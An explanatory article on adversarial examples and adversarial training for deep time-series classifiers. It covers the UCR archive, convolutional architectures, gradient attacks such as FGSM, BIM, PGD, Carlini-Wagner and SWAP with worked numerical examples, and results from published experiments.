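# Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training for Deep Time-Series Classifiers

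## Time-series classifiers and adversarial examples

A time-series classifier assigns a whole sequence of measurements to one of several classes. The sequence might be a heart trace, a recording of engine noise or the infrared spectrum of a food sample. Many of the best classifiers are neural networks, but a very small, carefully computed change to the input can often change the network's answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

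In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) trained a network to distinguish Robusta from Arabica coffee beans by their spectra, curves that record how a sample absorbs light at each wavelength. The network classified one Robusta spectrum correctly, but classified it as Arabica after the researchers added a small perturbation. Arabica costs more, so a seller able to tamper with the recorded spectrum could pass off Robusta as Arabica.

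### The task and the UCR archive

A univariate time series is an ordered list of T real numbers, X = [x₁, x₂, …, x_T]. A multivariate series has several parallel lists, or channels, such as a wristband's recordings of acceleration along three axes. A training set pairs each series with its class. The classifier learns from these pairs to assign a new series a probability for each class, and it predicts the class with the highest probability. Ismail Fawaz (2020), in *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification*, gives the example of a model trained on heart traces from healthy people and from patients with a heart disease to classify a new person's trace. The values must be ordered, but not necessarily by time. For example, researchers treat a coffee spectrum, which is ordered by wavelength, as a time series.

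The standard test bed for univariate series is the UCR archive, a public collection from the University of California, Riverside. It grew from 16 datasets in 2002 to 85 in 2015 and 128 in 2018 (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, *The UCR Time Series Archive*, 2018). Each dataset has a fixed training and test split so that other laboratories can reproduce results exactly. In the older releases, the curators also z-normalised each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Dau and colleagues defend this with GunPoint, a dataset that tracks the hand of an actor who either draws a gun or points a finger. Absolute hand height would help a classifier slightly, but this advantage would disappear if the camera zoomed in or an actress wore high heels.

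The training sets are small. *Deep learning for time series classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2018), a review that compares nine kinds of deep network on the 85-dataset version, reports between 16 and 8,926 training series per dataset, with 50 or fewer in twenty of them. Coffee has 28 training series and 28 test series of 286 points each (dataset table in *Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis*, 2023), so misclassifying one more test series lowers accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Dau and colleagues describe a researcher whose results on some datasets differed from theirs by as much as 6%, although both had run the same deterministic algorithm. One side had rounded the data to six decimal places and the other to eight.

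Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced all 128 datasets in the archive to their sources and concluded that 52 of them pose no real prediction problem. Three of these come from a study of bleeding in pigs, but the task is to identify which of 52 pigs produced the trace. In 41 datasets, the test set is not independent of the training set, because identical series appear in both or because the split mishandles shared subjects or recordings. In 49 datasets, including Coffee, the values are ordered along an axis other than time. Coffee's documentation also does not make clear whether two measurements of the same physical sample were split between the training and test sets. Swelam and colleagues still consider the archive reasonable for comparing algorithms. A difference between two training methods is therefore meaningful, but the percentages themselves may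 not carry over to a hospital or a factory.

Multivariate work has its own collections, chiefly the UEA archive with 30 datasets and, more recently, the larger MONSTER and Multiverse.

### A convolutional network for sequences

The network in the coffee example is a residual network, or ResNet, with eleven layers, the first nine of which are convolutions. A convolution slides a short list of weights, called a filter, along the series. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. These sums form a new series. For example, the filter [1/3, 1/3, 1/3] computes a moving average, and the filter [−1, 0, 1] gives large values wherever the series rises. Training sets the weights. Each convolutional layer has many filters, so one input series becomes 64 or 128 parallel series, each marking where a certain pattern occurs.

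Batch normalisation follows every convolution. The network trains on small batches of series, and batch normalisation subtracts the batch mean from each filter's output, divides by the batch standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. At test time there may be no batch, so the network uses averages of these statistics stored during training. After normalisation, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) sets negative values to zero.

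The nine convolutions form three blocks of three layers. In each block, the filters span 8 time steps in the first layer, 5 in the second and 3 in the third. Each layer has 64 filters in the first block and 128 in the other two. A shortcut adds each block's input to its output, which makes a deep network easier to train. With these filter lengths, each output value of the third block depends on at most 40 consecutive time steps of the input. Global average pooling then averages each of the 128 resulting series over time, which leaves 128 numbers whatever the input length. A final softmax layer converts these into class probabilities and has only 258 parameters for a two-class problem such as Coffee.

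The fully convolutional network (FCN), which Wang, Yan and Oates proposed in 2017 together with the ResNet, has three convolutional layers of 128, 256 and 128 filters and no shortcut connections. *InceptionTime* (2019) introduced an ensemble of five networks whose layers apply several filters to the series at once. Recurrent networks instead process the series one step at a time, carrying forward a summary of the earlier steps. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found in their review that researchers rarely use recurrent networks for time-series classification, since they are designed to give an output at every step, learn poorly from long series and are hard to run in parallel.

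The classic alternative to neural networks is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new series the class of the most similar training series. It usually measures similarity by dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches or compresses time to align two series before computing the distance between them. In the 2018 review, deep networks significantly outperformed this method, and the ResNet performed statistically on par with the best ensembles of the time. *GENADA* (2026), a paper on generating adversarial time series, still treats a later version of one of those ensembles, HIVE-COTE 2.0, as a strong baseline.

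### Measuring a perturbation

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 when it is 0.1. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient is a list of T numbers, one per time step, and each is the rate at which the loss changes as that measurement increases. A single backward pass through the network computes all T numbers, of which there are 286 for a coffee spectrum.

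Write X′ for the changed series. It is an adversarial example if the network's prediction for X′ differs from its prediction for X and the change stays within a perturbation budget ε:

‖X′ − X‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for a norm, which expresses the overall size of the changes as one number. The L∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest change at any time step. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on the L∞ norm lets the attacker alter every step a little, whereas a limit on the L2 norm lets the attacker concentrate the whole change in one step.

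Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used an L∞ budget of ε = 0.1 in their attacks on the UCR archive. One unit in a z-normalised series is one standard deviation of that series, so each measurement can change by up to a tenth of a standard deviation. If a heart trace has a standard deviation of 0.2 millivolts, each sample can shift by up to 0.02 millivolts. A perturbation that uses the full budget at every step has an L2 norm of 0.1 × √T, compared with √T for the series itself, and therefore has one per cent of the signal's energy. An attacker limited only by that L2 norm could instead add a spike of 1.7 standard deviations to a single point of a coffee spectrum, which would be easy to see in a plot.

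A principled way to choose a perturbation budget is to base it on the precision of the data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) reasoned that a classifier should ignore any change too small for the sensor or storage format to register. An image with 8 bits per pixel, for example, discards everything below 1/255 of its range. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues describe the budget of 0.1 for time series as a heuristic choice that follows earlier work on images, not one based on precision. Whether a tenth of a standard deviation is above or below the instrument's noise varies by dataset.

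An adversarial example is only interesting if the true class has stayed the same. Anyone can check this for a slightly altered picture of a panda, but few people can identify a bean from its infrared curve. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* that labelling a time series may take expertise. Researchers therefore mostly rely on the budget instead of a visual check, assuming that a change within ε preserves the class. This assumption is safer for some datasets than for others.

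### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and gradients. Black-box attackers lack this access, but how much else they know varies widely. Karim and colleagues gave their black-box attacker only the predicted class, without probabilities or access to the training data. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also use the term for a setting where the attacker knows more. They computed perturbations on their ResNet and then fed the altered series to an FCN trained on the same data.

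An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a class the attacker chose in advance. In the best-known demonstration of a targeted attack, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered varied photographs so that an image classifier labelled them all as ostriches (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*). The distinction disappears when there are only two classes, as in 31 of the 85 older UCR datasets, because only one wrong answer is possible. For example, if the classes are Robusta and Arabica, a Robusta sample can only be misclassified as Arabica.

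Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test series that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after an attack, and is meaningful only when the attack and perturbation budget are specified. On the 28 series in the Coffee test set, the ResNet had a clean accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of 50% under a simple one-step attack. The 50% is only an upper bound on the network's accuracy under the worst perturbations within the budget, since a stronger attack might cause more errors.

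### Early work and two questions

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy and colleagues, who found them for image classifiers in 2013 by searching for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images. Work on time series followed in 2018, when Oregi, Del Ser and colleagues attacked nearest-neighbour classifiers in *Adversarial sample crafting for time series classification with elastic similarity measures*. These classifiers have no usable gradient, so the attack took gradients from a smoothed version of the model. It was tested on one simulated dataset. In early 2019 two groups attacked neural networks, and each wrote that it knew of no earlier attack of its kind. Karim and colleagues trained a second network to produce the perturbations and attacked an FCN,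 a fully connected network and a nearest-neighbour classifier with DTW on 42 UCR datasets. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues applied two gradient-based attacks developed for images to the ResNet on all 85 UCR datasets.

Both groups named adversarial training as the remedy. This method computes adversarial examples against the model's current weights and trains the model on them. It was already several years old, and its inventors had claimed two separate benefits for it from the start.

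One purpose of adversarial training is to protect a classifier from attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that adversarial training cut its error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The question for time series is whether adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool, and with which attacks. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) ranks adversarial training among the most powerful defences, but says it requires a lot of computation and is often weak against kinds of attack not used in training.

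In the MNIST experiments, adversarial training also reduced the error on clean test digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. It acted as a regulariser, something added to training to help a model do better on unseen data. It is unclear whether it does the same for time series, though a classifier with only 28 training examples would benefit from regularisation. Protection against adversarial examples and clean accuracy can move in opposite directions, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. On a test set of 28 series, a gain of one or two correct answers is too small to show that clean accuracy has improved.

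## Why a small perturbation can change the prediction

The best-known explanation of adversarial examples starts from a classifier much simpler than a neural network. A linear classifier multiplies each measurement xₜ by a weight wₜ, adds up the products, and picks a class according to whether this score, w·x, lies above or below a threshold. Suppose an attacker may change every measurement by up to ε. The score moves furthest if the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Each time step then contributes ε|wₜ|, and the contributions add up:

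largest shift in the score = ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_T|)

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this sum has one term per measurement, while the max norm of the perturbation stays at ε regardless of the number of measurements. Many individually negligible changes can therefore add up to a large change in the score.

If each weight has magnitude 0.02 and ε = 0.1, each time step contributes 0.002 to the shift in the score. The score shifts by about 0.05 over 24 steps and by 1.0 over 500 steps. If the score is the log-odds of a class, a series with a probability of 0.70 has a score of 0.85. Lowering the score by 0.05 reduces the probability to 0.69, while lowering it by 1.0 reduces the probability to 0.46 and flips the prediction.

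Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less. If each measurement moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift over 500 steps is 0.002 × √500, or about 0.045. A classifier can therefore classify correctly despite ordinary sensor noise and still fail on a perturbation that is no larger at any step. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range in the direction given by the weights.

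### From linear models to neural networks

A network built from convolutions and ReLUs is piecewise linear. Around any input there is a region, possibly tiny, in which it behaves exactly like a linear model whose weights are given by the gradient. For a small enough ε, the worst perturbation therefore raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute entries of the loss gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses this approximation, taking one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) reports that the average size of the gradient predicted the vulnerability of image classifiers almost perfectly, whichever of several methods was used to train them.

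Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests this by counting the linear pieces that a straight line crosses between an image and its FGSM counterpart. The line crossed many pieces, although both images should lie on the same one if the argument were right. On one of two image datasets, it crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces as a line in a random direction. The gradient along the line also differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer pieces than ordinary networks, which makes them more linear.

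Time-series results also contradict the claim that too much linearity is the cause. If a two-class network were linear over the whole perturbation budget, one FGSM step would be the best possible attack, and repeating smaller steps with a fresh gradient each time would gain nothing. *GENADA* compares the two attacks on a residual convolutional network, with budgets between 0.3 and 0.4. The single step changed 6.4% of predictions on GunPoint and 22.7% on Strawberry, while the repeated version changed 98.9% and 96.9%. The gradient at the original series was evidently a poor guide to the network's behavior a few tenths of a standard deviation away. The additive part of the linear argument is still compatible with these results, since it needs only a gradient that stays useful over short distances.

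### Series length

The worked example overstates how much easier long series are to attack than short ones, because it uses the same weight size for both. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues noted that weights in real networks depend on the number of inputs. Starting weights are usually divided by the square root of that number to keep a layer's outputs at a similar size, so the worst-case shift grows with √T instead of T. In the example, weights of 0.02 at 500 steps correspond to 0.09 at 24 steps, which raises the worst-case shift for the short series from 0.05 to 0.22. The researchers proved the square-root rule for a wide class of untrained networks and tested it on trained ones by copying pixels to enlarge small photographs up to eightfold in each direction. This added no information and left accuracy unchanged, but vulnerability rose with the square root of the number of pixels unless training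 strongly penalised large gradients.

In principle, even this weaker rule should not apply to the ResNet used on the UCR archive. However long the input is, one measurement can influence at most 40 positions of each series that reaches the global average pooling layer, and the averaging divides that influence by T. Each gradient entry is therefore roughly G/T, where G depends on the network's weights but not on the length. Adding up T such entries gives G, so the worst-case shift is about εG for any length. With G = 10 and ε = 0.1, the shift is about 1.0 whether the series has 24 steps or 500.

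This calculation assumes that training produces the same G at every length, which is doubtful. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved a matching result for untrained networks that shrink their input by average pooling alone, and then trained 20 networks with each of three ways of shrinking it. The networks with average pooling were harder to fool than those that skipped positions or kept only the maximum. But they remained more vulnerable than the theory predicted, and their gradients were about ten times larger after training than at the start. This is probably because averaging dilutes real evidence along with the perturbation. If two classes differ only in a burst of 40 steps, averaging over 500 steps makes that burst faint, so training has to enlarge the weights before the network can give a confident answer. In other work on images, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps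 of Convolutional Layers* (2022) recommends average over max pooling, and *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) reports that the success of FGSM against a vision transformer varied with the pooling method.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that ItalyPowerDemand, whose 24-step series are the shortest in the UCR archive, was the second hardest of the 85 datasets for both of their attacks. Changing the prediction for the series they plotted took a perturbation budget of at least 0.3, three times their usual one. They attributed this to the attacker having fewer points to change. That is a good explanation for a linear model with fixed weights, but their network ended in global average pooling, so each point should have more influence when there are fewer of them.

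The cause may be something other than length. The task in ItalyPowerDemand is to classify a record of electricity demand as coming from the winter or the summer half of the year, and records from the two halves may differ by much more than 0.1 at many steps. A 24-step series also fits inside the ResNet's 40-step window, so the network can respond to the whole shape at once instead of averaging over brief details.

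Three simulated datasets, CBF, Two_Patterns and synthetic_control, were also among the six hardest to attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggested that people had designed these classes to match human intuition, so that changes too small for a person to notice could not alter them. Noise in the data may also explain the result. CBF consists of three simple shapes (a cylinder, a bell and a funnel) with random noise at every step, and a network trained on such data has to ignore small fluctuations. The simulated series are also fairly short, at 60 to 128 points, which makes it hard to separate the two explanations.

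How the datasets are ranked also matters. DiatomSizeReduction was the only dataset on which the attacks did not lower accuracy, but the ResNet classified only 30% of it correctly before the attacks. The datasets are few and differ in many ways besides length, so the ranking is weak evidence about the effect of length itself. Resampling the same series to several lengths, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did with photographs, would be a much better test.

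### Fragile features and small margins

The linear argument explains how small changes add up, but not why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. One explanation is that some features in the data predict the class, but a tiny change can reverse them. Suppose a faint ripple in the spectrum is slightly more common in Arabica than in Robusta. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it encourages the network to use the ripple, even though an attacker could add or erase it with a small perturbation.

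The main evidence comes from images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) perturbed training images towards a wrong class and relabelled them with that class, so the new training set looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on it still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that was useful for real classification.

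There is much less evidence for time series. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) describes the related problem of shortcuts as largely unexplored in this field. Shortcuts are superficial cues that a model uses in place of the intended pattern. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues plotted the internal representation of the Ham dataset, which contains spectra of Spanish and French hams, and saw the attacked series move towards the opposite class. This fits the idea of fragile features, but it would happen under any explanation, because the final layer's output can change only if its inputs change.

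*Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that puts most of the perturbation on a shapelet, the stretch of a series that best separates the classes. On a heartbeat dataset, the attack fooled InceptionTime on 82.6% of series. When it targeted a random stretch of the same length instead, it fooled the network on 81.9%, with a perturbation 15% larger in L2 norm. Each stretch covered half of the series, so a random one would usually include much of the shapelet. The similar results are therefore weak evidence that the network was almost as sensitive outside the shapelet as inside it.

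Another explanation is the shortage of training examples. The decision boundary is the surface where the classifier switches from one class to another, and the margin of a series is its distance from that boundary. Coffee's 28 training series are points in a space of 286 dimensions, and a great many boundaries separate them perfectly. Ordinary training does not guarantee a boundary that also gives new series a large margin.

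Simon-Gabriel and colleagues offer some support for this. As training went on, the gradients of their networks shrank on the training images and grew on the test images. Training beyond the point of lowest training loss could still raise test accuracy slightly, but it made the networks much less robust. They linked the gap between training and test gradients to earlier work by Schmidt and colleagues, who argued that robustness on new data requires more training examples than accuracy does. This is a concern for anyone using the UCR archive, whose training sets are small and on which Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained their ResNet for 1,500 epochs.

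Still, the number of training examples alone does not determine how easily a dataset can be attacked. CBF has only 30 training series but was one of the hardest datasets to attack, apparently because its well-separated classes make up for the small training set. FordA, a collection of engine-noise recordings, has more than a thousand training series, yet accuracy on it fell by 70.2% under the stronger attack, so a large training set does not guarantee wide margins.

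### Local detail, global shape and frequency

Any time series can be written as a sum of waves. The low-frequency waves make up its slow trends, and the high-frequency waves make up its changes from one step to the next. Several groups have suggested that networks are vulnerable because they depend too much on high-frequency local detail and too little on overall shape.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*, modified an attack on InceptionTime and tested it on all 128 UCR datasets. They added a term for the correlation between the original and perturbed series at different time shifts, giving more weight to shifts longer than a chosen midpoint. They tried ten midpoints per dataset and found that the attack tended to succeed less often as the midpoint increased. They concluded that the network relies more on local than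 on global information. This result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because moving the midpoint changes only the attack.

Their main experiment is a more direct test based on SWAP, an attack designed to exchange the probabilities of the two most likely classes. A modified version uses a Fourier transform to penalise the low-frequency part of the perturbation and so favour high frequencies. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the average L2 size of the successful perturbations.

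| Network | SWAP: success | SWAP: size | High-frequency version: success | High-frequency version: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | 73.6% | 1.060 | 73.8% | 0.740 |
| LSTM-FCN | 72.6% | 1.150 | 72.9% | 0.645 |
| MACNN | 58.0% | 0.831 | 59.4% | 0.489 |
| ResNet18 | 90.7% | 0.501 | 90.8% | 0.323 |
| TS2V | 65.1% | 1.361 | 65.3% | 0.855 |

The frequency term shrank the perturbations by 30% to 44% and changed the attack's success rate by at most 1.4 percentage points, so the marked improvement that Li and colleagues report is mainly in perturbation size. Much of the low-frequency content in the original perturbations was evidently unnecessary. A plain penalty on L2 size shrank the perturbations less, by 12% for InceptionTime at almost the same success rate, although a stronger penalty might have shrunk them more.

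They also conclude that models designed to use global information resist attack better, citing TS2V, which learns a general-purpose representation of a series. Their results are mixed. TS2V required larger perturbations than MACNN, a convolutional network, under all five attacks, but four of the five fooled TS2V more often. The two networks also differ in many other ways, so even a clear result would not have shown that global information was the reason.

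Adding white noise to the series before they entered the network had a larger effect. SWAP's success rate against ResNet18 fell from 90.7% to 76.2%, and the average perturbation more than doubled. Smoothing the series, which removes high frequencies instead of masking them, lowered the success rate to 80.7%. Adding noise also reduced the clean accuracy of InceptionTime, LSTM-FCN and MACNN. These results fit the suggestion that noisy simulated datasets are hard to attack because their noise trains the network to ignore small fluctuations. They contrast with an early control experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which training on random noise left the error on adversarial digits between 86% and 90%, about the same as without noise.

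Later work on time series confirms that attacks can succeed without low frequencies. Gu and colleagues removed the lowest quarter of the frequencies from their perturbations and rescaled the rest. In the heartbeat test against InceptionTime, this changed the success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. The complete attack also worked on MiniRocket, which applies a fixed set of filters and trains only a linear classifier on top. A model can therefore be vulnerable without learning fragile filters.

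Attacks do not need high frequencies. *CPR* (2025), a paper on heart traces, notes that high-frequency noise is easy to detect and describes smooth perturbations that imitate the shape of a heartbeat as a severe threat. The look of a perturbation can also be a misleading guide to which frequencies the network is sensitive to. Gu and colleagues criticise FGSM for producing conspicuous low-frequency square waves, whereas *GENADA* reports visible high-frequency artefacts from the same method. Both can be right, because FGSM takes the sign of the gradient, which turns it into a series of flat stretches and sudden jumps. Such a series contains both low and high frequencies, whatever the network is sensitive to.

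Image research suggests that the relevant frequencies depend on the architecture. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the high frequencies from adversarial images and then restored them step by step. For convolutional networks, accuracy first rose to about 40%, then fell to zero as the middle and high frequencies returned. For transformers, which compare patches from across the whole image, accuracy began to fall at low and middle frequencies. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), an image network with smoother first-layer filters was more accurate than its baseline under attacks with budgets of up to 1/255 of the brightness range.

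If the pattern carried over, a transformer for time series might resist high-frequency attacks but still be open to smoother ones. The comparison in *GENADA* does not separate frequencies, but its results on three datasets show that even ranking architectures is hard, because the order changes with the attack. The convolutional network was the easiest to fool on every dataset under the repeated gradient attack, followed by the transformer PatchTST and then a recurrent network, but it was the hardest to fool on two of the three under a single FGSM step. The recurrent network's best result is also doubtful. On PowerCons, a dataset of household electricity use, the repeated gradient attack changed only 11.3% of its predictions, but a trained attack network changed 67.4%.

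## Gradient-based attacks on time series

The standard white-box attacks differ in how often they compute the gradient and in what they try to optimise with it.

### FGSM, BIM and PGD

FGSM moves every measurement by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss:

X′ = X + ε · sign(∇J(X, Y))

Here J is the loss, Y is the class whose probability the attacker wants to lower, and ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the series. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, so a measurement that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly.

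The basic iterative method (BIM), which some papers call iterative FGSM, takes several smaller steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient before each one:

X₀ = X

Xᵢ₊₁ = clip(Xᵢ + α · sign(∇J(Xᵢ, Y)))

If a measurement has moved more than ε from its original value, the clip function sets it to the nearest value within ε of the original. The number of steps multiplied by α must be at least ε, or the attack cannot change any measurement by the full ε. Each step requires one backward pass.

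A series of four points is enough to show the difference. Take X = [−1, 1, 1, −1], which is already z-normalised, and a small classifier whose score s is the log-odds of class A:

s = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 2.7 − 3 · ReLU(2x₂ + x₄ − 1.02)

The classifier predicts A if s is positive and B if s is negative. For X, the input to the ReLU is 2 − 1 − 1.02 = −0.02, so the ReLU outputs zero and s = −2 + 2.7 = 0.7. This gives class A a probability of 0.67. We assume A is the correct class, so lowering s raises the loss. The gradient of s at X is [1, −1, 1, 1], so the attacker should lower x₁, x₃ and x₄ and raise x₂.

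With ε = 0.1, FGSM gives X′ = [−1.1, 1.1, 0.9, −1.1]. The linear part of the score falls to 0.3 and the input to the ReLU rises to 0.08, so s = 0.3 − 0.24 = 0.06. The probability of class A is 0.51, so the classifier still narrowly predicts A.

BIM with α = 0.05 first moves in the same direction as FGSM, but half as far, to [−1.05, 1.05, 0.95, −1.05]. The score is now 0.41. The input to the ReLU has risen to 0.03, which switches the ReLU on and changes the gradient of s to [1, −7, 1, −2]. The last entry is now negative, so the attacker should raise x₄ instead of lowering it. The second step gives [−1.1, 1.1, 0.9, −1.0] and a score of 0.4 − 0.54 = −0.14. The classifier now predicts B, although no measurement has moved further than it did under FGSM. Two more steps would raise x₄ to −0.9 while clipping held the other three measurements in place. The score would then be −0.34, the lowest possible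 within the perturbation budget.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is BIM with a random starting point inside the budget. Attackers often run it from several starting points and keep the best result. In the example, starting with x₂ raised by 0.03 and the other points unchanged would have switched the ReLU on, so x₄ would have moved in the right direction from the first step.

The same attack can be stronger or weaker depending on its settings. Tariq, Le and Woo (2022), in *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, ran PGD for 40 steps with the step size α and the perturbation budget ε both set to 0.1. Making each step as large as the whole budget loses much of the benefit of taking small steps.

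### Carlini-Wagner and SWAP

FGSM, BIM and PGD fix the size of the perturbation and push the loss as high as they can. The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017 looks for the smallest perturbation δ that changes the answer. In its untargeted L2 form, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(Z_Y − Z_other, 0)

Z_Y is the network's raw score for the original class, before the softmax, and Z_other is the highest raw score among the remaining classes, both computed for X + δ. The second term becomes zero once Z_other reaches Z_Y, and the optimiser then minimises only the size of δ. The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the optimiser tends to leave the series unchanged, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. The attack therefore repeats the optimisation for several values of c, which makes it much slower than BIM.

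For the four-point series, the smallest change that brings the score to zero has an L2 norm of about 0.10. Nearly all of that change is a 0.097 increase in x₂. The two BIM steps produced a perturbation with a norm of 0.17 because they moved x₁ and x₃ by the full budget, with little effect on the score.

Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *SWAP*, also wanted small perturbations, but they specified the probabilities that the network should output after the attack. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes, SWAP aims for

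- γ(p₁ + p₂) for the class that was first
- (1 − γ)(p₁ + p₂) for the class that was second

and leaves the other classes as they were. With the usual γ of 0.48, probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become targets of 0.432, 0.468 and 0.10. The attack then minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the network's output is from this target distribution. It takes 1,000 gradient steps and clips the perturbation at 0.1. The steps follow the gradient itself, not its sign, so measurements with little influence hardly move.

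With γ set to 0.5, which targets an exact tie, the attack rarely succeeded on Beef, a dataset of meat spectra. Slightly lower values of γ raised its success rate to around 90%.

Dong and colleagues attacked InceptionTime on all 128 UCR datasets. SWAP changed 53.4% of predictions, compared with 45.2% for FGSM and 43.5% for BIM. The successful perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.77 for SWAP, 1.98 for FGSM and 1.13 for BIM. With a penalty on L2 size, SWAP still succeeded on 52.3% of series, and the average norm fell to 0.54. The 18% improvement reported in the paper's abstract is relative to FGSM and amounts to about eight percentage points.

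SWAP surprisingly had a higher success rate than BIM, although both had a limit of 0.1 per time step and only BIM is designed to maximize the loss. The reason may be numerical. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is close to zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero. SWAP's target is far from certainty, so its gradient stays large. This could explain SWAP's lead, but not why BIM did worse than FGSM, which uses the same loss. Success rates also vary between papers. SWAP's 53.4% is well below the 73.6% that Li and colleagues recorded for the same network and archive.

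### The 2019 experiment on 85 datasets

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran the first large test of gradient attacks on time series, which most later papers still cite. They attacked ResNet with FGSM and BIM, both with ε = 0.1, and left BIM's step size and number of steps at the defaults of CleverHans, a software library of attacks.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues reported that FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%. The text is ambiguous, but the results they released for each dataset show that these are reductions in percentage points. Mean accuracy was 83.2% before the attacks, 40.0% after FGSM and 27.3% after BIM. FGSM therefore removed 52% of the original accuracy and BIM removed 67%.

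The same results give an average fall of 55.89 points for BIM, exactly one point less than the published 56.89. The published figure is probably a misprint, although Ismail Fawaz repeated it in his 2020 thesis.

| Dataset | Accuracy before attack | After FGSM | After BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 91.8% | 33.9% | 21.6% |
| Beef | 76.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| SmallKitchenAppliances | 78.9% | 40.5% | 21.9% |
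| Wafer | 99.8% | 86.6% | 7.3% |
| Mean of all 85 | 83.2% | 40.0% | 27.3% |

The researchers chose FordA, Beef and SmallKitchenAppliances to illustrate practical risks. Each FordA series consists of 500 measurements of engine noise, and the task is to detect a fault. Someone might alter the readings to hide an engine problem or pass an emissions test. FGSM reduced accuracy by 57.9 percentage points and BIM by 70.2, both to well below the 50% expected from guessing.

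The Beef dataset contains spectra of pure beef and of beef adulterated with heart, tripe, kidney or liver. The network classified 23 of the 30 test series correctly before the attacks, six after FGSM and three after BIM. With so few series, the falls of 56.7 and 66.7 points are imprecise estimates. The attacks were also untargeted, so an attack counts as successful even if the network labels a sample containing heart as tripe. The figures therefore do not measure how often adulterated beef would pass as pure.

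Each series in SmallKitchenAppliances records a day of electricity use at two-minute intervals, and the classes are kettle, microwave and toaster. A household might want to hide which appliance it was using. Accuracy fell by 38.4 points under FGSM and 57.0 under BIM.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that BIM left the network with lower accuracy than FGSM on 77 datasets in the archive, while FGSM did more damage on four and the attacks tied on another four. They compared the attacks with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences on each dataset by size and checks whether the ranks favour one attack more than chance would allow. The p-value was at most 10⁻¹⁵. The four datasets where FGSM did more damage all contain finger-bone outlines, and the difference on each was at most three points. The gap was much larger on Wafer, where BIM's repeated steps nearly destroyed the network's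 accuracy and FGSM's single step barely reduced it.

The attacks lowered the probability of the class the network had predicted, without using the true label, so they could accidentally correct a wrong prediction. This probably explains why accuracy on DiatomSizeReduction rose from 30.1% to 46.7% with FGSM and to 34.6% with BIM.

On a dataset with two classes, an attack that flips every prediction also corrects every mistake, so the accuracy after the attack equals the original error rate. BIM's results match this pattern on Ham (80.0% accuracy before the attack and 20.0% after), Yoga (87.2% and 12.8%), Strawberry (96.2% and 3.8%) and Herring (64.1% and 35.9%), so it probably changed the prediction for every series in these test sets. If it did, the networks classified no series correctly both before and after the attack, and a robust accuracy that counts only such series would be zero. The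 average fall of 55.9 points therefore understates how vulnerable the networks were.

### Why FGSM stalls at larger budgets

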